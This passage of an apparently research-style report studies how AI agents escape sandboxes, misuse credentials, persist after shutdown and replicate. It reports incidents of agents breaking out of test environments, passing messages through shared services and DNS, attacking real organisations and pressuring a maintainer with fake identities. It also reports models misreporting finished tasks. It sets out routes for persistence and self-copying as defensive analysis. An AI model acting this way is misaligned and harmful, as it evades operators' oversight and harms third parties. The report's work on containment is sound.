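Newer models soon surpassed these results. Marchand and colleagues added four models released within two months of the paper's first version, and one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, solved every task at least once in five attempts. They compare this with 56% for Opus 4.5, which is probably the share of tasks it solved at least once (10 out of 18). The newer models also had budgets of 100 million tokens, forty times the original, so the improvement does not come from the models alone. Mythos Preview failed 14 attempts, and the sandbox crashed during all of them. In real use, a crash would end the agent's run and might alert the operator.

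Models have exploited every class of weakness in the public benchmark, including the kernel flaws they failed to exploit in the first round. A grader could reasonably assume that a model like Mythos Preview can escape a container with a known, unrepaired weakness from one of these classes. The results do not support the same conclusion about a well-configured, fully updated container inside a virtual machine. The benchmark does not cover previously unknown flaws, attacks on the virtual machine layer or on hardware, persuasion of the people in charge, or escapes under active monitoring.

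Marchand and colleagues cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that containers alone "don't contain" because of flaws in the kernel they share.

A sandbox can also leak because of a mistake in the test setup. While developing the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended routes out, including default login details left in the virtual machine. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a separate tool called SandboxEval checks an evaluation framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while the framework runs untrusted code. In most of the 2026 incidents, such a check would have been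 more useful than measuring the model's skill.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing unreleased models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking exercises, with its usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the company's training and test environments were supposed to have no internet access, and most agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package manager that OpenAI hosted internally.

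The actual boundary was much weaker because Artifactory had its own internet connection for downloading software, and OpenAI had given many workloads the same login, which let agents store files there. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, using Artifactory as a message board without needing to exploit a flaw. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

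OpenAI missed several chances to notice the gap. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found some cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the network, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents generated so much traffic that Artifactory went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the flaws it knew about, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents again had internet access and a message board, this time one that used folder names.

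On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines containing their sandboxes. When OpenAI's network controls stopped one of them from connecting to the internet directly, it went through Artifactory instead. Over the following days, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents were looking for solutions to their exercises.

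Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI investigated only after a security alert on 19 July about unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials, and it connected that activity to the intrusion the next day. Its agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory nearly eight weeks earlier.

A useful grade would have covered the whole system, including the facts that Artifactory was connected to the internet and that agents could leave data there for one another. Rating each container separately would have given a reassuring result, since each held one agent with access to one internal service. Yet Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. A grader could have seen both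 facts about Artifactory without knowing of any particular flaw, and both were still true after the rebuild.

### Open paths at Anthropic, Google, Meta and Moonshot

After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents involving six runs. In each incident, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

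The test machines were supposed to have no internet access, and Anthropic told the models so in its prompt. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, the machines had a live connection. In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model attacked the real one. In another, the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

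The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed any of them until the review in late July, including the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

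Someone grading network access from Anthropic's prompt or its understanding with Irregular would have recorded "none", although a test connection from inside one of these machines would have shown "open internet". Anthropic lists checking all internet access paths beforehand among the missed precautions. Such a check is easy to run and does not require a model to misbehave. However, it is better at finding open paths than indirect ones, and a simple connection test at OpenAI might have failed just as the agent's direct attempt did. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, argues that operators must also keep verifying the boundary while the agent runs.

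Google had a similar problem in May with another evaluation by Irregular. Raftari, drawing on press reports, describes a test environment that was supposed to be closed but had internet access. Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations, in one case by guessing a password and in the other two by using credentials it found in public repositories. Google said the model stopped in all three cases, but it did so only after gaining access. The incidents became public through reporting in September, and Google has published no technical account of them.

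Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August. According to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), a testing partner's error gave one of Meta's models internet access it was not supposed to have, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. The sequence of events matches Anthropic's case, but Meta has released much less detail.

The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is harder to classify. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Frontier Security in which the model went online, downloaded the answers from the code-sharing site GitHub and read them instead of solving the task. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* adds that the model used no complex exploit and did not hack any third party. The version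 tested was publicly available, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had been testing unreleased models or models with reduced safeguards.

Frontier blamed the sandbox, which came from AISI's testing framework. According to Forkast, the framework's standard container setting restricts internet access, but users can override it, and AISI does so in some of its own tests. AISI does not count behaviour under those conditions as an escape. Frontier wants maximum isolation by default, with network access only by explicit choice. The dispute shows why a grade should record the settings of a particular run. A grader who knew only which sandboxing software was used could not tell whether Kimi K3 had crossed a boundary or used a connection that somebody had left on.

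### When the internet was open on purpose

In AISI's own incident, the agents' internet access was intentional. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

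Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and AISI found no attempt to break out of them. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It expected the agents to attack only the simulated network, but it had not specifically told them to leave the rest of the internet alone, and no technical barrier stopped them.

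The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation, and discovered the problem on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI is right that this was not a sandbox escape, but it meets this report's broader definition of an escape because the agents acted outside the scope their operators had set. The virtual machines also failed to isolate the runs from one another in practice. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. With open internet access, any public website can serve the same purpose as Artifactory did at OpenAI.

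In this case, a network grade would have been correct from the start, because AISI knew that access was open. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Operators therefore need to reassess a network setting when they install a more capable model, even if the setting hasn't changed.

### Configuration errors or feats of capability?

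In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Some security professionals see the whole series of incidents similarly. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, the head of the security firm Horizon3.ai recalls similar breakouts in 2019, including one where a misconfigured firewall let an agent leave a home network and start scanning other systems. He accuses the leading AI companies of fear-mongering. Others at the same conference were surprised that the companies lacked the internal controls to see such behaviour in real time.

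This explanation fits Anthropic, Google and Meta well, because the barrier was missing and getting out took no special skill. The attacks that followed at Anthropic and Google were also fairly simple. Anthropic's models exploited weak passwords and pages that required no login, and Gemini used guessed or exposed credentials. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended. Kimi K3 needed even less skill, since it only had to find a connection and download a file.

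The OpenAI case fits much less well. The company had blocked direct access, and the block worked when an agent tested it. Agents got around it by finding previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and they needed further flaws to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI made serious configuration mistakes, such as sharing one login among many agents, but fixing the shared login did not contain the agents. The 2019 example from Horizon3.ai involved default credentials and a misconfigured firewall, so it offers little reason to dismiss the OpenAI case as familiar.

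Even where the barrier was missing, capability affected how much harm followed. Anthropic's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. An agent that gave up after a few minutes might not have broken into anything, even with the same open connection. An operator might therefore have the same configuration error for years and learn of it only after installing a model that can exploit it.

Anthropic has also revised its July claim that its models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded in September that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. This weakens the claim that alignment played only a small part, but it does not change the finding that the network was open.

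Graders need different evidence for the two kinds of failure. Operators can find most open paths by testing their own configuration. To estimate resistance to an attack like the one at OpenAI, they need to have a capable model attack the sandbox and its supporting services, and even this test covers only the flaws that model could find.

### What a sandbox can and cannot settle

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, examines the incidents from outside the AI industry. He presents himself mainly as an evaluator of other people's arguments. He criticizes OpenAI's response because one of its teams saw the message board in late May and did nothing, and because the company rebuilt Artifactory in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. On this account, some of the failure came from poor maintenance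 and slow reactions, which better isolation software would not have fixed.

Other parts of Green's account are less encouraging for sandboxing. The agents escaped through a chain of unknown flaws in the only service they were allowed to contact, and operators cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported. After the incident, OpenAI cut off outbound connections from its research containers, removed Artifactory from that environment and required virtual machines for all such work. Yet Green reports that in September the company paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS to contact a remote chatbot. DNS, which translates website names into numerical addresses, was never meant for conversations, but a lookup can carry a little text in each direction, much like the covert channels that Lampson described.

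Sandboxing still has an advantage over safeguards that depend on the model's good behaviour, because a blocked connection stays blocked whatever the model believes about its situation. Anthropic's engineers describe containment as supervising what an agent can do instead of what it does, and say they have put most of their effort into it. They also report that many of their most surprising security failures have occurred there.

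Limiting an agent's connections also does not control how it uses the ones it needs. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, discusses a gym-booking agent whose operators had restricted which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. The imagined company has the same problem. If it blocked every connection except those to its mail server and its cloud provider, its assistant could still email a stranger or rent a computer, because the assistant needs those connections and their passwords to do its job.

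## Credentials, tools and what an agent can reach with them

A network link lets an agent contact a service, but a credential (a password, key or token that proves an identity) determines what the service will do for it. Anyone can connect to a cloud provider, for example, but renting a machine there requires an account. When OpenAI's agents visited Hugging Face through the company's web cache, the tokens they found let them create a repository as well as read pages.

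A credential can also keep working after the imagined company cuts off the sandbox. If the assistant has copied its cloud key to an outside machine, a program there can still use the key.

### Five properties to record

A credential often grants far more permissions than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository, a task that needs two read-only tools. If the user logs the assistant in with a broad, older type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

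Five properties of a credential bear on escapability. The right-hand column gives invented values for the assistant's cloud key.

| Property | The assistant's cloud key |
|---|---|
| What it opens | The whole cloud account |
| How long it lasts | No expiry date |
| Whether the agent can read it | Yes, in a settings file |
| Whether it can create others | Yes, it can issue new keys |
| How fast the operator can revoke it | Unknown, because nobody has tried |

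Cloud platforms already sort permissions in ways that help assess the first property. Amazon's cloud service, for instance, classes every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. These classes reflect what an action does, not how sensitive the data is, so reading a public notice and reading a customer's medical file are both "Read". Some credentials also open several services. According to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*, tokens for agent-building platforms often carry permissions for a whole account and its connected services.

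Agents' tokens typically last longer than human session tokens (*AI Identity*, 2026), partly because a task can run for days without a new login. An expiry date helps, but an agent can make many calls before even a short-lived token expires.

An agent that can read a key can copy it elsewhere. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a remedy called credential separation, in which an intermediary holds the key, checks each request and carries out the operation itself. The agent can still do anything the intermediary allows, but it cannot copy the key.

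Without this separation, keys often reach the model by accident. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) summarises a study that found credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people add to agents. Debug logging caused 73.5% of the vulnerabilities, because scaffolds often feed a program's printed output back to the model. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings resembling keys in public posts and comments by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, although these strings may not have been working keys.

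If a credential can create others, revoking the original may leave the new ones working. Almost all organisations in a survey by the security company Permiso said their AI systems could create or modify identities and permissions (Biometric Update, *Lack of visibility into AI agents and identities brings threats to orgs*). *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions" that limit what an agent may grant to other agents. Some token formats let a holder pass on no more authority than it has.

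Revocation takes time to spread through a system, because services may have stored the token and requests already under way will finish. The useful measurement is therefore the time from the decision to revoke until the last request that succeeds. In a survey reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), organisations most often cut off an agent by disabling its identity or revoking its session tokens, and a small share had no revocation mechanism. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that agents could check for revocation more often than other software, because they usually work slowly enough that the delay added by checking would not matter.

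### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, each user or program gets only the privileges its job requires. The principle suits containment because it does not depend on the agent's intentions. As Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons or evades detection.

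Organisations rarely limit even ordinary software to the privileges it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. General-purpose agents are harder to restrict because their tasks vary, so permissions that cover every task will exceed what almost any single task requires.

Noyan tested whether software could choose permissions task by task. The data covered an invented company with six departments, 15 types of permission and 600 tasks, each labelled with the minimum permissions it required. Limiting an agent to its department's permissions cut exposure by 27.9% compared with granting every permission, with riskier permissions counting for more. Adding a small model that predicted the necessary permissions from the task description increased the reduction to 84.4%.

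However, the small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, more than double the limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use. The 84.4% reduction in exposure includes these mistaken removals. Anyone who can alter the task description can influence which permissions the agent receives.

Operators can instead have the agent ask a person whenever it needs more access. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor whose users approved 93% of such prompts. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but prompts that users approve this often deserve little credit in a grade unless someone has tested which requests users refuse.

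Under a proposal called "elastic least privilege", an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can get others for limited periods. Each temporary permission draws on a budget, and more powerful permissions use it up faster. In the proposal's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9, and the agent can hold a temporary permission for at most 60 minutes divided by its weight.

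The system forbids some combinations outright. One rule prevents a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something outside. As a session gets closer to a forbidden combination, the system multiplies its costs by 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination already present. The factor is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two, and the system refuses to add the third.

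The paper simulates this scheme with illustrative numbers but does not test it with real agents. The scheme assumes that the agent can act only through the component that issues permissions, which the paper describes as its most demanding assumption. A spare key in a settings file would be enough to violate that assumption.

### What deployed agents hold

Recent measurements suggest that broad, long-lived credentials are common. *99% of repository access tokens never expire* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from BlueFlag Security on software development accounts. Of the repository tokens measured, 99% had no expiry date, 84% allowed changes to code, and 47% had gone unused for more than 90 days without anyone revoking them. The token figures cover all automated tools, not only AI. Of the developer and service accounts that AI agents operated under, 68% had administrator permissions. In six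 in ten organisations with AI activity, agents used tokens that could copy every repository.

Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. Pogorelec's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their credentials and connections. Some of these may run only once a quarter. Seventy percent of all agents were connected to at least one service that Arrakis classed as sensitive, and 19% had keys or tokens in their configuration that never expired.

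Both companies sell security products, and their customers may not be typical. In an academic study, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Of 7,973 live servers, 40.55% were open, meaning they required no credential, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a system that lets a user grant an application limited access to an account. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal customer records. A list of an agent's credentials would omit any open servers the agent can reach.

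None of these studies gives a typical number of credentials per agent, and even that number could mislead. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes some always-on agents in which every add-on gets the agent's full privileges when it loads and outbound calls share one set of credentials. To know what an agent could do, an operator has to work out how its tools and credentials combine.

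### Calculating reachability by hand

Reachability is everything an agent could affect through any chain of the tools and credentials available to it. Mathematically, it is a closure, calculated in rounds. The first set, H₀, contains what the agent has at the start. Adding everything it can obtain or do in one step gives H₁, and repeating the process gives H₂ and so on, until a round adds nothing new. The calculation must end because the sets never shrink and the list of possible effects is finite. The method resembles the attack graphs used in computer security, except that it starts from the agent's own tools.

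Suppose the company's assistant has four tools:

- a file reader
- an email program
- a rental program, which can rent cloud machines and do nothing else
- a shell, which runs commands inside the sandbox

The agent has two credentials, a mailbox login and the cloud key described above. Both are in a settings file that the file reader can open. The sandbox allows connections only to the mail server and the cloud provider. In the table below, the middle column shows what each round adds, and the last column shows the results of the same calculation after the company removes the rental program.

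| Round | With all four tools | Without the rental program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read files, including both credentials; send email; run commands in the sandbox; rent a machine | Read files, including both credentials; send email; run commands in the sandbox |
| 2 | Issue new cloud keys; run programs on the rented machine | Issue new cloud keys; rent a machine |
| 3 | Contact any public address from that machine | Run programs on the rented machine |
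| 4 | Nothing new | Contact any public address from that machine |
| 5 | | Nothing new |

The assistant ends with the same reach whether or not it has the rental program. Without the program it needs one more round, because it has to send its request to the cloud provider from the shell, using the key from the settings file. The calculation also shows that the shell can issue new keys with the cloud key, which the rental program cannot do and no tool was meant to allow.

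If the company moves the key out of the sandbox to an intermediary that accepts only rental requests, the assistant can still rent machines but cannot issue keys. If the company also removes the rental program and blocks the assistant's access to the intermediary, the assistant can no longer rent machines or do anything that depended on renting them.

This conclusion holds only if the list of possible steps is complete. If the cloud provider would send a password-reset link to the assistant's mailbox, the assistant might use it to regain access. Other agents can add steps too. Arrakis found agents that could pass a task to another agent that had different credentials and receive the result, so the first agent benefited from permissions it didn't have. The calculation therefore has to include the tools and credentials of every agent that will accept tasks from the assistant.

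Software can do the same calculation on a larger scale. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026), of Waseda University's law school, built a checker that traces which functions each entry point of a trading application can reach and compares the result with a list of what its author had allowed. Takashita planted eight security holes in a copy of the application, and the checker caught all of them. The existing test, which searched the code for forbidden names, caught two. One of the holes it missed was a forbidden function that the program reached through a permitted helper.

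The checker did worse at first on a second application. It reported that three entry points could reach a dangerous function when 11 could, because it did not recognise two programming features that the first application had never used. Takashita fixed both faults, but the checker's perfect score on the first application had not revealed them.

### One agent's 143 tools

Takashita applied the same idea to a commercial coding agent. He had the agent list every tool its scaffold offered in one session, note whether each was visible from the start, and assign it to one or more of 10 broad classes of effect. Of the 143 tools, the agent could see 43 at the start, and the other 100 appeared only after it used a search function.

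He had expected the hidden tools to conceal some effects, but the agent could reach all 10 classes with the 43 visible tools. For each class in turn, he then removed every tool whose description included that effect, except the shell. The agent could still produce the effect for five of the classes.

| Still reachable through the shell | No longer reachable |
|---|---|
| Write a file in the sandbox | Change an external service |
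| Start a process | Publish to a public place |
| Reach the network | Contact a person |
| Change the code repository | Start another agent |
| Read secrets stored in the environment | Act at a future time |

According to Takashita, the second group of effects was contained only because the shell had no credentials to send messages, publish, schedule work or start agents. But the first group includes reading stored secrets, so this containment would fail if somebody left a suitable key where the shell could find it.

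*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that one of them, OpenCode, removes tools by name, hiding a tool from the model entirely when a user denies it. OpenCode also checks the text of shell commands against its permission rules, which closes part of the gap that Takashita found. By default, though, it allows most actions inside the project.

The inventory is weak evidence about agents in general. It covers one session of one product, and one author designed and reported it. The agent classified the tools from their descriptions, and nobody tried to produce the effects. Takashita also notes that the product can require a person's approval for individual calls. The inventory did not record these requirements, so some of the "reachable" effects might have needed approval.

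The classes are also very broad. An agent counts as reaching "change an external service" whether it can change one service or 40. The 100 hidden tools added no new class, but they may have given the agent access to services that the first 43 tools did not. A grader would need to list the specific accounts and systems the agent can reach.

### What a snapshot leaves out

An inventory taken at one moment can also miss tools and credentials that an agent receives later. Takashita explains the problem with four computers, numbered 0 to 3. A defender wants to keep 0 and 1 apart from 2 and 3. The links between the computers alternate:

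| Step | Working links | Links between the two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0–1 and 2–3 | None |
| Odd | 0–2 and 1–3 | Both |

A defender who inspects the network on an even step sees no links between the pairs and blocks nothing. But a message can go from 0 to 1 on that step and from 1 to 3 on the next. Takashita calls the number of links between the pairs at one moment the instantaneous cut, which here is 0 on even steps and 2 on odd steps. The temporal cut is the number of different links that connect the pairs at any time during a period. Here it is 2, and a defender who does not know the schedule must block both links permanently.

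In a version of the network with 16,384 computers, there are no crossing links 93% of the time, but the defender must still block 8,192 links. Takashita designed that network to change constantly, so it is little evidence of how large the gap is elsewhere. On monthly maps of the real internet from 2024 to 2026, after he excluded growth, only about 1.5 times as many links crossed at some point as in a typical snapshot.

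Watching for longer helps if the schedule is fixed. When all the crossings happen at one step in a cycle of T steps, a defender who watches w steps in a row has a w/T chance of seeing them. If the system can choose its moment after the watching stops, the chance falls to zero unless the defender has watched the whole cycle. Takashita puts his coding agent in the second case because it decides when to load its hidden tools.

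An audit can miss credentials that an agent holds only briefly. Suppose a company gives its AI assistant a payroll login for ten minutes every Friday night. An audit on Monday of the credentials the assistant holds would not find that login. A grader should therefore list every credential that the deployment can issue to the agent, including those the agent doesn't hold at the time of the audit.

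A list like this doesn't show how long an agent holds its access. In one of Parkinson and colleagues' simulated tasks, an agent that obtained temporary write access only when it was ready to make a change held it for 6 minutes instead of 20. It could still reach the same things over the whole task, but it had less time to misuse the access. A grade should record how long an agent has access as well as what it can reach.

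An agent still has what it read after its temporary access ends. In another of their simulated tasks, hidden instructions in a public message lead an agent to borrow access to eight private repositories. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws this access, after the agent has held it for 11 to 18 minutes per repository. About 15 minutes later, the agent tries to publish something, and the system refuses because the session has held private data. An inventory of the agent's access at that moment would have shown no private repositories.

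## Surviving a shutdown and making copies

Revoking an agent's access does not undo what it has already set up. If the imagined company revokes the assistant's cloud key and ends its session, a machine the assistant rented last week keeps running, and a program on that machine could start more agents. A grader therefore has to check what would survive each step of a shutdown and how easily the agent could make copies that the operator would also have to find.

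### What survives a revoked login, a restart and a reboot

Human intruders have the same problem, because they often lose access when somebody restarts the machine. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can make such access last. In each of 203 tasks, the agent starts with limited access to a machine, as if an attacker had already broken in, so skill at breaking in does not affect the score. The agent has to install a harmless test program using the machine's own facilities. The evaluation software then takes away the agent's login and disrupts the machine, following a plan the agent never sees.

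The benchmark has six levels, and an agent gets credit for a level only if it has passed all the lower ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the strongest and weakest of five agents passed at each level. All five agents used the same scaffold and had three attempts per task.

| Level | What the agent must achieve | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its files and settings are valid | 74.9% | 47.8% |
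| 2 | The machine's own software has registered them | 56.2% | 36.0% |
| 3 | The program runs under normal conditions | 48.3% | 29.1% |
| 4 | It still runs after the evaluator revokes the original credentials | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| 5 | It recovers after the evaluator restarts services and kills processes | 45.8% | 28.6% |
| 6 | It returns after a reboot, or after the evaluator restarts or rebuilds its container | 44.8% | 28.1% |

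The evaluator requires a new random code after each disruption, so the agent cannot pass with old output. It also checks that the machine's own software restarted the program. To succeed fully, the agent must also leave the machine's legitimate services undamaged, which lowers the final scores to 42.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 27.6% for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.8% with another scaffold, Codex CLI, but that figure excludes 22 tasks that the scaffold's safety policy blocked in all three attempts.

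Most failures happened before the evaluator disrupted anything, and the largest drop was between writing valid files and getting the machine to accept them. Once a program was running normally, it usually survived. Of the tasks that reached level 3, 93% also passed level 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97% for Kimi K2.6. A reboot is therefore unlikely to remove a program that an agent has installed properly.

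Security settings made more difference. On 128 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues compared results with and without controls such as a requirement for signed software. With the controls on, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 40.6% to 13.3%, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 18.8% to 5.5%. Agents often treated a refusal as an ordinary error and repeated the blocked command with small changes, but they sometimes neutralised a control. Another 65 tasks required a lasting presence on machines that the agent could reach only indirectly, and success rates on these ranged from 10.8% to 29.2%.

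These scores could be too low for a real deployment, because each attempt ended after 40 turns, whereas the agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for many hours. They could also be too high, because nobody in the test was watching the agents or changing the defences in response.

An operator can carry out similar disruptions on its own deployment and look for what remains. For the imagined company, the results might look like this:

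| What the company does | What could remain |
|---|---|
| Ends the assistant's session | Saved files, scheduled runs and rented machines |
| Revokes the cloud key | Any keys the assistant issued earlier, and machines already running |
| Restarts the assistant's service | Scheduled runs, which begin with whatever notes the assistant saved |
| Rebuilds the sandbox from a clean copy | Everything outside it, including sent email and rented machines |

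The assistant would not need to know how to break into systems to do any of this. Tasks that relied on scheduled or event-triggered programs were among the hardest in the benchmark, with an average success rate of 19.2%, but the company has given its assistant a scheduler for its work.

### Six channels through a reset

Many agents also go through a milder kind of shutdown, the context reset, as part of their normal work. The scaffold discards the text the agent has been working with, and the next run starts from a summary and whatever the agent saved elsewhere. Takashita used his inventory of one coding agent's 143 tools to count the channels through which its work could survive a reset.

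He found six, carried by 66 of the tools. The agent could:

- commit a change to the code repository
- change an external service
- publish something
- send a message
- schedule a future run
- start another agent

None of the six channels is network access itself, and all six stayed open when Takashita removed the tools he had classed as reaching the network. Messages and publications still travel over some network, but the agent had separate tools for them. Cutting a sandbox's connection would therefore not close these channels if the scaffold carries out the agent's requests from outside the sandbox.

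The channels need different responses. A scheduled run restarts the agent without further help, so an operator who wants it to stay off should cancel scheduled runs early in the shutdown. A commit or a message affects a later run only if something reads it, and a person can review it first. Blocking all six channels would prevent most of the agent's useful work, because it delivers its results through them.

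The count is tentative because the inventory behind it is tentative, and Takashita did not carry out a reset to see what remained. If the scaffold saved the working text, the agent would have another channel that the inventory missed.

### Three routes to another copy

An agent could start further copies in three ways, and each requires something different from the deployment.

**A copy of the weights** can run without the original operator. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model normally cannot read its own weights, but an agent with access to the file system that holds them could copy them and start a new instance. The agent also needs a machine with enough memory on its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run large models.

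The size of a model's weights gives defenders some help. Those of Qwen3.5-122B, a mid-sized model, take up about 119 gigabytes. Copying them out of a network would take 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, but 11 days at one megabit per second, which gives someone time to notice. This protection disappears if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, because the agent can fetch them from a public site after it reaches the new machine.

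**Starting a new scaffold that calls the same hosted model** requires much less. The agent copies its software, instructions and notes to another computer, and the new copy sends requests to the same model service. An ordinary computer without GPUs is enough, and the files are so small that a limit on outgoing data would hardly slow the transfer. However, the copy needs a credential that the model service accepts from the new machine. The provider can therefore stop every copy that uses the credential by revoking it, even without knowing where the copies are.

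**Spawning sanctioned sub-agents** requires only a tool for starting them. Many scaffolds provide one so that an agent can divide a large job. The sub-agents usually run on the operator's own systems, where the operator can count and stop them. The risk is that the operator approves each request separately and loses track of the total.

| Route | What the deployment must allow | Who could stop it |
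|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Access to the weights, a way to move them and a machine with suitable GPUs | Whoever guards the weights, before they leave; afterwards, whoever controls the new machine |
| New scaffold, same hosted model | A model-service credential that works elsewhere, and any connected computer | The model's provider, the credential's owner or the new machine's host |
| Sanctioned sub-agents | A tool for starting agents | The operator |

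If the imagined company's assistant uses a model that another firm hosts, the assistant cannot reach the weights. But it can rent a computer, and its ability to start an independent copy there depends largely on whether it can read the credential for the model service. Keeping that credential with an intermediary outside the sandbox would make it much harder to start a copy this way.

An agent can also combine the routes. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental program that put a full copy of an open-weight model on machines with GPUs. On weaker machines it installed only the surrounding software, which sent its requests to the nearest full copy. This resembles the hosted-model route, except that no company runs the service, so none can refuse the requests or close the account.

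### RepliBench and the 2025 baseline

The most detailed early measurements come from AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025. AISI worked backwards from successful replication to the abilities it would require, which it divided into four domains: obtaining model weights, obtaining resources such as money and computers, replicating onto those computers, and persisting there. The domains contain 20 families of tasks and 86 tasks in total. In one family, the agent must install a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy must then be able to do the same. For safety, the tasks use simulated cloud and payment services where possible.

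The best model in the *RepliBench* paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 in their hardest versions. Models could rent cloud machines, write programs that spread by themselves, and get past simple security to copy model weights. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up agents that kept running reliably. AISI adds that they struggled against more realistic protections for the weights.

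The 50% figure is lenient because the score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model with only a 7% chance of success on each would score above 50%. This standard is reasonable if an agent can retry unnoticed, but a failed attempt to copy protected weights might trigger an alarm.

According to AISI, a model that cannot do the benchmark's component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that can do all of them may still fail to combine them. If four stages each succeeded 60% of the time, independently, the whole sequence would succeed only 13% of the time. Low scores are not fully reliable either, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not attempted, and some refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

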